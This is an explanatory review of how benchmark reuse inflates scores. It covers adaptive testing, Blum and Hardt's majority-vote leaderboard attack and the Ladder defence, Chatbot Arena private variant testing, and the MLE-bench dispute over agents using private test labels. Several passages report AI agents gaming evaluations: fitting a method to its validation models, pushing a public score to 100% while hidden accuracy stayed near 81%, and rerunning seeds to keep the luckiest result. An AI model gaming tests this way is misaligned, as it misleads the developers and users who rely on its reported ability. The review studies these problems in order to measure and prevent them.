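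Chen and colleagues measured what the agent had learned by freezing its final memory and testing it on separate items. In five shuffled orders of the coding benchmark HumanEval, Janus gave higher and more consistent scores with both memory methods they tried. On two other benchmarks, they also froze the memory at five points in the sequence of tasks. Without Janus, the scores often rose at first and then levelled off or fell, so the last tasks could undo useful lessons from earlier ones. Janus uses more computation, and it needs grades on the earlier tasks that it repeats.

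### When the tester picks the next question

In *adaptive testing*, the grades determine which question comes next. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied the method to language models. They first used the results of 102 models to estimate two numbers for each item: its difficulty $b$, and its discrimination $a$, which is how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. For a model of ability $\theta$, the chance of a correct answer is

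$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

The *Fisher information* of an item, $a^2p(1-p)$, measures how much the grade on that item would sharpen the estimate of $\theta$. If $a=1$, the information is 0.25 for an item that the model has a 50% chance of solving, but only 0.09 for one that it has a 90% chance of solving.

The test starts with the same question for every model. After each answer, the software updates its estimate of the model's ability, $\theta$, then picks the unused question that is most informative at that estimate. The next question is usually easier after a wrong answer and harder after a right one. Because a weak model gets easier questions than a strong one, the final score is the estimate of $\theta$ rather than the share of correct answers.

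Hofmann and colleagues tested six language models at many points during their training, using each model's score on one benchmark to predict its rank on another benchmark of the same ability. With ten items per benchmark chosen adaptively, the predicted rank was off by an average of 10.1 places, compared with 20.0 for accuracy on ten random items. With 500 items, the gap narrowed to 8.3 against 9.1. The adaptive scores also fluctuated less from one point in training to the next. Adaptive selection mostly avoided questions with errors in the answer key, because such questions tend to have low discrimination. The main limitation is that items none of the original 102 models solved all get the same maximum difficulty, so they can't measure a much stronger model precisely until someone updates the estimates.

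An adaptive test sends its grades to the tester's software, not the model, but a model with memory may be able to infer them from the difficulty of the next question. Suppose the model answers 398 to 17 × 24, and the next question is 6 × 7. If the model still has the first question in its context and knows how the test works, it can infer that 398 was wrong. A much harder second question would have suggested that its answer was right. If the model couldn't tell whether its first answer was right, a reliable signal would give it one bit of information. If it judged the change in difficulty correctly only 80% of the time, it would gain 0.28 bits.

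A stateless model receives only "6 × 7". An easy question may suggest that the software's current estimate of the model's ability is low, but that estimate could have followed either a right or a wrong answer. The model also has no record of the previous question, 17 × 24, so it can't compare the two or learn anything about the earlier one.

### What human tests add

Adaptive tests for people work the same way. *Integrating Curriculum-Based Dynamic Assessment in Computerized Adaptive Testing* compares the software to a human examiner who asks a somewhat easier question after a wrong answer. *A narrative review of adaptive testing and its application to medical education* explains that candidates can't change earlier answers when a test adapts by difficulty, because the software has already used those answers to choose later questions. The rule also stops candidates from taking an easier question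 as a hint to correct their previous answer, though they can still use the hint on later questions.

The review also warns that candidates may memorise or share questions, so an adaptive test needs a large bank of items. A test that always opens with the same item is especially vulnerable. The adaptive test of medical knowledge in *Leveraging computerized adaptive testing for cost-effective evaluation of large language models* starts with a random item instead.

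People can change how they work during a test even without grades. *Individual Differences in Strategy and the Item-Position Effect in Reasoning Ability Measures* describes research on the Advanced Progressive Matrices, a test of abstract reasoning. Participants reported that they at first worked out the answer before looking at the options, but relied more on eliminating options as the test went on. Those with a larger working memory kept to the first strategy for more items. The same item may therefore measure a different mix of skills near the end of a test than near the start. But later items in this test are also harder, so a change in strategy could be a response to either position or difficulty.

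### How to measure an order effect

With very few tasks, a tester can try every order. *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns* (2026) tried all six orders of three datasets that models trained on in turn. How much the standard models forgot depended heavily on the order, while a new design forgot little in any order. A test with 100 items has more than $10^{157}$ possible orders, so the tester has to draw some at random.

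The tester runs the system in several random orders, at least twice in each, with an empty memory at the start of every run. The score of run $r$ in order $j$ is then

$$S_{jr} = \mu + o_j + e_{jr},$$

where $\mu$ is the average over all possible orders, $o_j$ is the effect of the particular order and $e_{jr}$ is the noise of the particular run. Runs in the same order differ only through noise. If the averages for different orders differ by more than that noise can explain, order has an effect.

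*Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) reports both components for an agent on ALFWorld, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points for task order and 1.1 for the randomness in the model's output. At these values, six runs in a single order would estimate $\mu$, the average across orders, with a standard error of 1.9 points. Three runs in each of two orders would reduce it to 1.3, and one run in each of six orders to 0.9. Repeating one order averages out the randomness in the model's output but leaves the error from task order unchanged.

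Random orders can also show whether a default order is unusual. If the default were no different from a random order, it would score higher than all $M$ random orders with probability $1/(M+1)$, given the same number of runs for each order. With the two shuffled orders in the Salesforce study, that probability is one in three. With 19 shuffled orders, it would be one in 20. On WebArena, the gap in scores is better evidence than the default order's rank alone, because the two shuffled orders scored similarly and the default scored well above both. Still, two shuffled orders are too few to show how widely scores vary across orders.

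The total score can also hide learning, so the tester should plot accuracy by position over many random orders. One fixed order doesn't work because difficulty can also vary with position. In the default order of the web tasks, the success rate fell even without memory because the later tasks were harder. Over many random orders, each item appears early as often as late, so a stateless model's accuracy should be the same at every position, and a rising line is a sign of learning.

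In the invented test with 20 families of five items, an agent with memory and true grades would learn as it went. In a random order, it would start at 40%, reach about 64% halfway through and finish at 75%. Its expected total score would be 61.6% in every possible order, because its chance of answering an item correctly depends only on how many items from the same family came before.

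## What can be learned from repeated total scores?

A developer who can resubmit a whole test can learn from the feedback whether or not its questions resemble each other, because each attempt uses the same questions. Even if the questions remain secret and the feedback is a single number, the score can become a less accurate measure of the ability being tested.

Suppose a hidden test has 10,000 true/false questions. If a developer prepares a submission without any information from the answer key, its score differs from its accuracy on the wider universe of such questions only through luck. The standard error is at most 0.5 percentage points, and the luck is as likely to help as to hurt, so the score is unbiased. A standard bound covers many submissions at once. With 1,000 of them, there is at least a 95% chance that every score lies within

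$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2\times 1000/0.05)}{2\times 10{,}000}} = 0.023,$$

or 2.3 points, of the true figure.

The bound holds only if the developer fixes all 1,000 submissions before seeing a score. In practice, developers usually keep a change if it raises the total, and build on it. The change may have improved the system in general, or it may only suit these 10,000 questions. Later versions inherit the gain in either case. *Adaptive overfitting* is the inflation of the score by gains that are specific to these questions. The test is now a *reused set*, whose scores have influenced later submissions. To measure the inflation, the developer needs a *held-out set*, whose scores have not influenced any submission.

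### A majority vote of random answers

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that produces adaptive overfitting and nothing else. The attacker never looks at a question:

1. Submit 1,000 answer sheets filled in by coin flips.
2. Keep the sheets that score above 50%.
3. For each question, take the answer that most of the kept sheets give, and submit the result.

Each random sheet has an expected score of 50%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. About 500 sheets score above 50%. The upper half of a bell curve averages $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or 0.80, standard deviations above the mean, so the kept sheets score 50.4% on average. A kept sheet is therefore right on any one question with probability 0.504.

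That is a tiny advantage, but 500 sheets vote on every question. The expected number of correct votes is 252, or 2 more than half. The standard deviation of the number of correct votes is $\sqrt{500}/2$, or 11.2. The majority is right if the count comes out above 250, and the chance of that is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{2}{11.2}\right)=\Phi(0.178)=0.571,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. So the final sheet scores about 57% on the reused set. On new questions, a majority vote of coin flips is just another coin flip, and its accuracy is 50%.

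The first 1,000 scores are all within the 2.3-point bound. Only the last submission depends on earlier scores, and its score is 7 points too high. Picking the best of the 1,000 random sheets would have inflated the score much less, since that sheet scores about 51.6%. Most of the inflation comes from combining information from many scores.

For $k$ random submissions and $n$ questions, the same calculation gives

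$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{k}{\pi n}}\right)\approx \frac12 + 0.225\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}.$$

With 10,000 questions, 100 submissions would raise the score to 52.3%, and 10,000 submissions would raise it to 71%. The attacker could also reverse every answer on the sheets that scored below 50% and include them in the vote, which would raise the 57% score to 60%.

This attack doesn't need precise scores, although exact recovery of an answer key usually does. If the grader rounds to the nearest whole percent, the attacker can keep only the sheets reported at 51% or more. This leaves fewer sheets, about 160, but their average score is higher, at 50.8%, and their majority vote scores 57.6%. Blum and Hardt prove that the gain still grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$ if each reported score is off by as much as $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is a whole percentage point here.

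### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to publish less. A leaderboard has to show how good the best submission is, but it doesn't have to give an exact score for every attempt. Their algorithm, the Ladder, uses a step size $\eta$ and works like this:

1. Score the new submission on the hidden data, but don't publish the score yet.
2. If it beats the published best by more than $\eta$, round it to the nearest multiple of $\eta$ and publish it as the new best.
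3. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

Suppose the step is one point and the published best is 80%. A submission that scores 80.7% gets the reply "80%". The next scores 81.4%, and the leaderboard moves to 81%. A third scores 81.9%, and the leaderboard stays at 81% because the gain is less than a point. The developer learns that the first and third submissions did not beat the published best by a full point, but not whether they were slightly better or slightly worse, which is the information the majority vote needs.

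The guarantee covers any strategy the developer might use. However the developer chooses the submissions, the published figure stays close to the true accuracy of the best one so far, with a largest error of order

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

The proof works by counting the possible histories of the best published score. With a step of one point, that score can rise only about 100 times, so a short list of when it rose and to what value describes everything the developer has learned. This limits the number of submissions the developer could have been led to make, and the bound for fixed submissions can cover all of them.

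The guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. For 10,000 items and 1,000 submissions, the best choice of step guarantees, with 95% probability, only that the published figure is within about 16 points of the truth, a wider margin than the 7 points the majority vote gains against exact scores. A guarantee of within 5 points would take about 350,000 items for the same number of submissions. The result's strength is that the required number of items grows slowly with the number of submissions. Raising submissions a thousandfold, to a million, would increase it only to about 540,000.

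In an experiment, the Ladder did much better than its guarantee. Blum and Hardt used 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 determined the leaderboard, and adapted the majority vote to work as well as possible against the Ladder. The published score stayed within the range expected from the luckiest of the random submissions. With ordinary leaderboard scores, the inflation grew quickly with the number of submissions, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed near 50%. The Ladder gives the attacker little to combine because, even if every record counts, however small, 1,000 random submissions set only about seven records on average.

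Because a fixed step can be hard to choose before a contest starts, Blum and Hardt give a second version, in which a submission must beat the previous best by more than one standard error of the difference between the two. They replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality. Only two of the top ten places in the final ranking changed, and the differences were not statistically significant, so the restriction would have had little effect on honest contestants.

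A contestant with several accounts can get around some of the Ladder's protection, because each account has its own best score. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data the Ladder needs then grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts.

*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improves the guarantee by adding random noise. The grader adds noise to the new score and to the threshold it has to pass. If the noisy score passes by a set margin, the grader publishes the score with fresh noise and draws new noise for the next threshold. Otherwise, it publishes the previous best again. The noise limits how much any single item can influence what the developer sees, which makes it harder to fit a submission to particular items.

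The largest error then shrinks in proportion to $n^{-0.4}$ instead of $n^{-1/3}$, ignoring logarithms. Halving the error takes about 5.7 times as much data with the noisy version, 8 times as much with the original, and 4 times as much if the submissions are fixed in advance. Hardt also gives an attack that causes large errors in the original Ladder but not in the noisy one, and proves that no method can improve on the $n^{-1/3}$ rate if its published scores stay close to the raw ones.

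### The best score or every score?

The Ladder avoids the harder problem of giving an accurate answer about every submission. *More General Queries and Less Generalization Error in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Smith and colleagues, 2015) studies a general form of that problem, in which an analyst asks for a series of averages over a population and each question may depend on earlier answers. A model's accuracy is one such average.

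If the analyst fixes all $k$ questions in advance, the amount of data needed for a given accuracy grows as $\log k$. If the questions are adaptive and the analyst gets exact sample averages, it grows in proportion to $k$. The majority vote shows why, since a test needs about 500 items for every submission to keep the vote's gain below one point. Adding carefully chosen noise to each answer reduces the growth to roughly $\sqrt{k}$, and earlier work cited by Bassily and colleagues proves that no method can do fundamentally better when the population is complex enough.

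| What the developer sees | Data needed grows as | From 1,000 to 1 million submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Every score, submissions fixed in advance | $\log k$ | Less than double |
| The best score so far, through the Ladder | $\log k$ | Less than double |
| Every score with added noise | $\sqrt{k}$ | About 32 times |
| Every exact score | $k$ | 1,000 times |

The second row shows why the Ladder is appealing. A developer using it can adapt as much as in the last two rows, but the amount of data needed grows about as slowly as it would without adaptation.

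### Several ways to be the best

This protection depends on a single definition of "best". Many language-model benchmarks report separate results for areas such as mathematics, coding and reasoning, and users can weight them differently. In September 2026, Allouah and Duchi showed how this weakens the Ladder.

Suppose one system gets 10% of the maths questions and 90% of the coding questions wrong, a second gets 40% of each wrong, and a third gets 90% of the maths questions and 10% of the coding questions wrong. With equal weights, their average errors are 50%, 40% and 50%. A single leaderboard based on this average changes when the second system arrives but hides the third. For a user who cares only about coding, though, the third system cuts the best error from 40% to 10%. If the leaderboard has to serve that user as well, it must publish something about all three systems.

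Allouah and Duchi define the *frontier capacity* as the largest number of results that can arrive one after another, each becoming the best by a fixed margin under some allowed weighting of the criteria. With one criterion and a margin of one point, there can be at most 101 results, because the error can fall by a point only 100 times after the first. With ten criteria, and users who look at only one at a time, there can be at most 1,001. If users may weight the criteria however they like, the capacity grows exponentially with the number of criteria. After each improvement, feedback can influence the next submission.

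For any fixed number of criteria, the amount of test data needed still grows as $\log k$, where $k$ is the number of submissions, but the multiplier increases exponentially with the number of criteria. Once the number of criteria reaches a constant times $\log k$, the amount needed grows as $\sqrt{k}$, as it does when a developer can ask about every submission. A few criteria may be enough, since $\log k is small even for a million submissions. However, the theorem doesn't specify the constant, so it can't be used to determine whether a real benchmark with five or ten tasks has enough criteria for this faster growth. In a simulation with 36 criteria, 2,000 items and 4,096 submissions, the error in the published best score was more than four times as large when the weights changed as when they stayed fixed.

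The $\sqrt{k}$ requirement remains even if the leaderboard publishes only the approximate winner under each weighting, without scores. Allouah and Duchi also design a version of the Ladder for several criteria, which publishes a noisy set of results only if they improve on the best so far under some weighting. It works about as well as the theory allows, but can't remove the exponential growth.

They then attacked stored results from four language-model benchmarks. The attacker chose two good models with different strengths and built thousands of random "routers", each a fixed, randomly generated rule for which model answers each question. The attacker then used the feedback to identify promising routers and combined them by majority vote. The method follows Blum and Hardt's attack, but chooses randomly between two competent models' answers instead of between two labels.

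Under single-score feedback, the attacker saw a router's overall score only if it set a new record. Under multi-criteria feedback, the attacker saw a router's results on every criterion unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. A *false winner* is a final router that ranks first among the real models on the reused set but not on the held-out set. The table shows averages over 250 trials per benchmark.

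| Benchmark | Criteria | Routers with feedback, several criteria | Routers with feedback, single score | False winners, several criteria | False winners, single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,018 | 2.2 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 529 | 2.3 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 12,964 | 0.01 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM | 6 | 1,787 | 1.8 | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | | | | 95.2% | 48.5% |

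Most of the difference comes from how many routers the attacker got feedback on. With several criteria, the attacker got feedback on hundreds or thousands of routers and could combine many small chance gains. With a single score, the attacker usually got feedback on about two routers, and on HELM Lite almost never on any, because no random router beat the record the real models had already set.

The 48.5% average should be interpreted carefully because the individual rates range from 0.8% to 76%. Where false winners were common, the final router combined only a few record-setters, so its success probably came mostly from picking lucky routers out of thousands. The single-score condition also published every new record, however small, which the Ladder would not do. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, false winners fell to 8.4% with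 a single score but only to 66.8% with several criteria. Larger margins reduced the rates further but also began to hide real improvements.

No final router ranked first on held-out data in any trial. On HELM Capabilities, the average held-out rank was 5.67 with several criteria and 5.68 with a single score, so the additional feedback raised the reused score without making the router better.

These attacks also made a very large number of submissions: 32,768 on three of the benchmarks and 2,048 on LiveBench, or between 10 and 31 for every item in the reused set. A team that submits a few models a year makes far fewer, but a program that automatically searches for a higher score could make that many. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development encounters this problem.

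### What happened on ImageNet and Kaggle

Researchers looking for adaptive overfitting in ordinary use have found much less than the theory permits. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had used intensively for almost ten years. They built new test sets by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could, including the source of the images and the instructions for the people who checked the labels. They then tested old and new models on both the original and the new test sets.

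Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, chance could explain only about one point of the drop. The main remaining explanations were that years of tuning had fitted the models to the old images or that the new images were harder.

If adaptive overfitting had caused the drop in scores, later models should have lost more, because they had gone through more rounds of tuning on the same test. But the ranking hardly changed, and the better models lost less. On ImageNet, AlexNet, an influential early network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, while the best model on the original test fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Across all the models, each additional point on the old test went with about 1.1 additional points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021)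 concludes that the best strategy for doing well on the new test would apparently have been to keep improving on the old one.

There is also direct evidence that the images mattered, since a small choice in cleaning the data was enough to produce or remove the whole drop in accuracy. Recht and colleagues recorded how many workers agreed that each candidate image showed its labeled subject, and built three ImageNet test sets from the same pool. When they matched the original set's level of agreement, average accuracy was 11.8 points below the original. With only images that at least 70% of workers had selected, it was 3.2 points below. With the images that workers selected most often, it was 2.1 points above.

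This doesn't rule out adaptive overfitting. Recht and colleagues note that reuse might have inflated all the scores by about the same amount, which would leave the ranking intact. The smaller drop for better classifiers isn't conclusive evidence against overfitting either, since harder images alone can produce it. In the simple model Recht and colleagues describe, each image has a difficulty and each classifier has a skill. If the new images were harder by a constant amount, the best classifier should have scored 73.7% on them, based on AlexNet's drop. It scored 72.2%. The difference could include a point or so of overfitting, but each accuracy is uncertain by about a point, and a wider spread of difficulty among the new images would have the same effect.

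Kaggle contests allow a cleaner comparison because the public and final scores come from two parts of one test set. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* by Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019), which Allouah and Duchi cite, compared the two rankings in more than a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting across different kinds of data and scoring rules. In the photo-quality contest that Blum and Hardt examined, the top 50 submissions even did slightly worse on the public part than on the final part, though chance could explain the difference.

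Kaggle contestants, however, have a reason to avoid fitting the public part of the data, because they know the final ranking depends on the other part. A company that advertises its public benchmark score has no such incentive.

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why reuse does so little damage. Blum and Hardt suggest that people behave like the Ladder without meaning to. If a developer reacts only when a new system clearly beats the previous best, small lucky differences never influence the next design. Allouah and Duchi's results limit this explanation to benchmarks with one or very few main scores.

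Another explanation is that competing models are similar. The coin-flip attack works because its 1,000 sheets are independent, and any two disagree on about half of the questions. Luck typically makes their scores on 10,000 questions differ by about 0.7 points. If two good models disagree on only 5% of the questions, and each is right on half of those, the typical difference due to luck is about 0.2 points. Recht and colleagues observed that the networks they tested on CIFAR-10 shared many errors, which fits this explanation, but they found little evidence to favor it over Blum and Hardt's. Allouah and Duchi also mention the structure of the problem. For example, a test with many possible answers is harder to exploit because a random guess is rarely right.

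So the worst case is consistent with the measured cases. An attacker who guesses at random can gain 7 points with 1,000 submissions on a test of 10,000 items, while a decade of competition on ImageNet may have gained a point or none. But the reassuring studies cover image classifiers and contests from 2019 or earlier, in which people proposed the models and one score usually decided the ranking.

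### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

A developer can also inflate a score by testing several versions and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people write a prompt, compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method converts the votes into a score for each model. Users keep writing new prompts, so there is no fixed set of questions to memorise, but a score based on a limited number of votes still depends partly on luck.

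The researchers found that some companies could privately test many unreleased variants and choose which one to publish. Between January and March 2025, they identified 27 variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They saw none from academic laboratories. Testing variants side by side is a form of selection, and becomes adaptive only if the developer uses the results to build the next batch.

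Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model to measure the effect of luck alone. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. This 17-point gap is ordinary, because each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, and with that margin two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average. With the same margin, the luckiest of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high. In a second test, two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. That gap could reflect luck, a real difference in quality, or both.

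The paper also simulates the advantage for variants that really differ, but it gives conflicting figures. Its summary says that testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points, while the main text says that testing 20 raises it by about 50. Testing several variants clearly raises the best score, but the simulation is a poor guide to how much.

According to The Decoder, LMArena, which runs the site, disputed that submitting several variants automatically gives an advantage and said it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, replied on his weblog that this misses the main point, because a company can still release whichever variant scored highest and leave the other scores unpublished.

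LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* makes the stronger argument that the bias disappears quickly because released models keep collecting new votes. This is true of the part of the bias that comes from luck. Suppose a variant wins the private comparison with 20 points of luck in its first 2,000 votes. If all votes count equally, another 2,000 fresh votes would reduce the inflation to about 10 points, and 18,000 would reduce it to about 2. The score is therefore least reliable at launch, when it gets the most attention. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. In the copy of the reply on its Arena site, LMArena also said it would state explicitly that all developers may test several variants.

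Singh and colleagues also want the site to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three. Several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they say their experience submitting models there prompted the study. Cohere's stake in the rankings is a reason to check their argument, but the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on who ran it.

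A model can also raise its score by learning what Arena users like. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different shares of Arena data. On ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when that data made up 70% of the training mixture. There was little benefit on other tasks. New votes from the same users would still show this gain, because the model really has become better at satisfying them. Only a different test can show whether it has also become more useful to anyone else.

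## What happens when an agent sees its test score while it works?

A search agent uses a language model to write and revise programs, often for machine-learning tasks in which the program must predict the labels of test data. It can make and score a few dozen changes in a day, while a developer who resubmits a system to a leaderboard may take a year to make that many.

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent of this kind built at Meta. The agent keeps a population of candidate programs, ranked by score. When one of its eight workers is free, the software picks a program and gives it to a language model, which can explore the data, run experiments and fix errors before returning a changed version. Sometimes the software gives the model two programs to combine. It then scores the result and adds it to the population.

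The software picks the program ranked $r$ out of $N$ with probability proportional to $(N-r+1)^{1/T}$. With four programs and $T=1$, the best has a 40% chance and the worst 10%. With $T=0.5$, the chances are 53% and 3%. Programs with higher scores therefore have more descendants, so the data behind the score influence everything the agent writes later.

### Three ways to use a score

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) turned 75 past Kaggle contests into a benchmark for such agents. An agent wins a medal if its final submission would have ranked high enough among the human contestants, and the headline score is the share of attempts that win any medal. Agents can check whether a submission is valid as often as they like, but unlike Kaggle's public leaderboard, the check doesn't give a score.

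An agent can still get a *validation score* by setting aside part of its training data and testing each program on it. Suppose it writes three programs for a contest in which a medal requires 80% on the test.

| Program | Validation score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 81% | 79% |
| Second | 84% | 81% |
| Third | 85% | 78% |

With only the validation scores, the agent submits the third program and misses the medal. If the test score guides the search, the agent keeps the second program and builds its next ones on it. The agent could also work from validation scores while the software around it checks each program on the test and stops the run at the first medal. The agent then never writes the third program and gets 81%, even though no test score influenced how it wrote any program.

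### What stopping and choosing can add

If each submission has an independent 30% chance of a medal, the chance of at least one medal in five is

$$1-0.7^5=83\%.$$

An agent that wrote five such programs and submitted one at random would win a medal 30% of the time. If it instead submitted them one at a time and stopped at the first medal, it would be using the official grader to select the program, as Pass@K does, and would make 2.8 submissions on average.

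The increase is smaller when some contests are much harder than others. In Chan and colleagues' experiments, OpenAI's o1-preview won medals in 16.9% of contests with one attempt and 34.1% with the best of eight. If the model had had a 16.9% chance in every contest, eight independent attempts would have given 77%. The actual figure was lower because the model's chances varied widely between contests.

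A stopping rule can find a program that is better than the others, but reporting the highest score inflates the result even when all the programs are equally good. Suppose five programs each have a true accuracy of 80%, and each score has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, roughly what a test of 400 items would give. The highest of the five scores averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the agent reports 82.3% on average, although the winning program would average 80% on new tests.

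The same calculation gives an inflation of 3.1 points for the best of ten submissions and 5.0 for the best of 100. Programs scored on the same items share some of their luck, which reduces the inflation. If three quarters of the variance is shared, the inflation for the best of five submissions falls from 2.3 points to 1.2.

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes an easy way to exploit a visible test score. Many programs make random choices determined by a number called a seed. If the grader accepts a score from a single seed, an agent can run the same program with many seeds and keep the luckiest result.

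### How much of the gain survives on new data?

*cua-speedrun* (2026) asked a coding agent to find a way of predicting a model's score on 107 computer-use tasks from its results on 32 of them. The agent had data from six models. Each candidate method was fitted to five of them and tested on the sixth, rotating through all six, and the agent saw the resulting validation error. Over 34 candidates, that error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, which the researchers had kept out of the search, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00. One held-out model is a weak test, but the agent had clearly fitted its method to the original six.

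More validation data should make this harder. Hambardzumyan and colleagues divided each contest's available training data into 80% for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for choosing the final program after the search ended. Their agent, AIRA2, saw its score on the second part but not the labels. Earlier studies had reported that agents' test results got worse in long searches. With this setup, AIRA2's average position on the human leaderboards of 30 contests rose from the 81.5th percentile after 24 hours to the 83.1st after 72. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation, such as bugs and changing data splits, had caused the earlier decline.

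They also cite an experiment in which choosing the final program by its test score instead of its validation score raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points. Some of that gain would come from picking better programs and some from picking ones that scored well by chance.

Results can also differ between tasks within one study. *EliteTable* (2026) searched for programs that control simulated machines, using ten random seeds to score each candidate and 100 others for the held-out test. On four tasks, every final winner also beat the winner from its first generation on the held-out seeds. On Acrobot, where the program must swing up a two-part arm, the search scores rose but the median held-out change was negative, and the study doesn't establish why.

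Some agents can read the grader's code as well as see their score. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) gave three search methods access to the code for a set of signal-processing tasks, including the fixed test cases. Their scores on those cases rose by 0.093 on average. On new kinds of signal and noise, the average gain was only 0.009, with one method gaining 0.066 and the other two each losing 0.020. Access changed the score by less than 1% on a circle-packing problem, where the goal is a single arrangement and there are no new cases to handle.

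The gap can be even larger if the agent can read the labels, as in *Chasing the Public Score*. In that study's pilot, a simulated user kept asking GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 for a better public score. The public score reached 100% in all ten runs, while average accuracy on 200 hidden examples stayed near 81%.

### The dispute over the MLE-bench leaderboard

In *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)*, hundredwz (February 2026) submitted LoongFlow, an agent that had won medals in 62.66% of attempts. AtrixTang objected that LoongFlow's published code graded each candidate on the private test answers and used the score to guide the search. They considered this a form of data leakage and asked for a separate "Oracle / Skyline" track. JunnHuo asked for clearer disclosure, because nobody could check the methods of teams that kept their code private. Joe Needham, a maintainer of the benchmark,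 replied that publishing code was optional and accepted the entry on 20 February.

AtrixTang also argued that an agent that sees its test scores can't overfit, because it discards changes that do badly on the test. But it could still overfit to those test items, and its test score wouldn't reveal this.

A version of the project page for OpenAI's *MLE-Bench* lists LoongFlow and a higher-scoring agent, Disarray (77.78%), on the main leaderboard, marked "Known Leakage". The mark depended on teams reporting their own use of leaked test labels. The maintainers later moved both entries to a separate list. Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Team Reclaimed the Top Spot*, an article favourable to a rival agent from Baidu, dates that change to 23 March.

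By 26 March, a user had opened an issue on the benchmark's page on GitHub, the code-sharing site, alleging that agents still on the main list had used test-set grades too. One was Baidu's Famou-Agent, which had three entries, including the new leader at 64.44%. The user cited a file in the agent's public code that graded candidates on the private test. According to the issue, the file converted each test score to a number between 0 and 1 and added 1 for a bronze medal, 2 for silver or 3 for gold. A search that used this total would rank any program with a medal above any program without one.

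The Famou-Agent team had said that its agent used feedback only from a separate validation set. The file doesn't show whether this was true of the submitted runs, because they may have used different code. BenMyoung pointed out in *Add DALPHA MLE-Bench Results* that the link for the leading entry led to the agent's first version, not the one submitted.

The issue also named KAPSO, an agent from Leeroo that scored 50.67%. KAPSO's paper discloses that the agent's runs used test results, stopping early if the official grader awarded any medal. It is unclear how much this helped. Stopping early would have made no difference if the agent would have submitted the same program anyway, but it could have saved a medal if the agent would otherwise have switched to a worse program.

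The user who opened the issue wanted to return to a single leaderboard, with columns for hardware, outside knowledge and test-set feedback. By the user's count, 15 of the 28 entries on the main list had published complete code, eight had published less than that and five had published nothing. Moving entries to another list therefore punished teams for being open, while teams that disclosed little were assumed to have followed the rules.

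That is a good argument for requiring disclosure, but the issue's comparison with hardware is less convincing. According to the issue, some teams had an estimated seven times the computing power of others at most, and nobody had shown that test-set feedback mattered more. Faster hardware can help an agent write a better program, but the program is still tested on data that the search didn't use. With test-set feedback, the search has already used the data that produces the final score. If a column disclosed this, readers would know that the agent had feedback, but not how well it would have done without it.

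Even published code may not show what an agent saw. BenMyoung's team submitted Cobra Agent, which used a grading command that produces the full test score and medal results. MLE-bench also provides a validity check that hides these results. When another user, snl3576, asked why the team used the full grading command, BenMyoung answered that they had started with it because it was readily available, and that the agent saw only whether its submission was valid. The published code discarded the command's output, but part of the software that ran the command remained private, so outsiders couldn't fully confirm the answer.

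OpenAI paused submissions on 24 April 2026, and BenMyoung's team waited for new criteria. On 14 May, during the pause, warlockee (2026) submitted another agent in *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)*, with a formal disclosure. It states that the software does not expose any signals derived from the held-out test set to the agent during a run. That clearly rules out a search guided by test scores. It is less clear whether it rules out a stopping rule based on those scores, because the surrounding software can end a run without showing the agent anything.

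### When the rules provide the score

WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, openly gives models the kind of feedback that caused the dispute. A model gets five submissions per run and sees its program's output and test-set accuracy after each of the first four. The score for the run is the best of the five.

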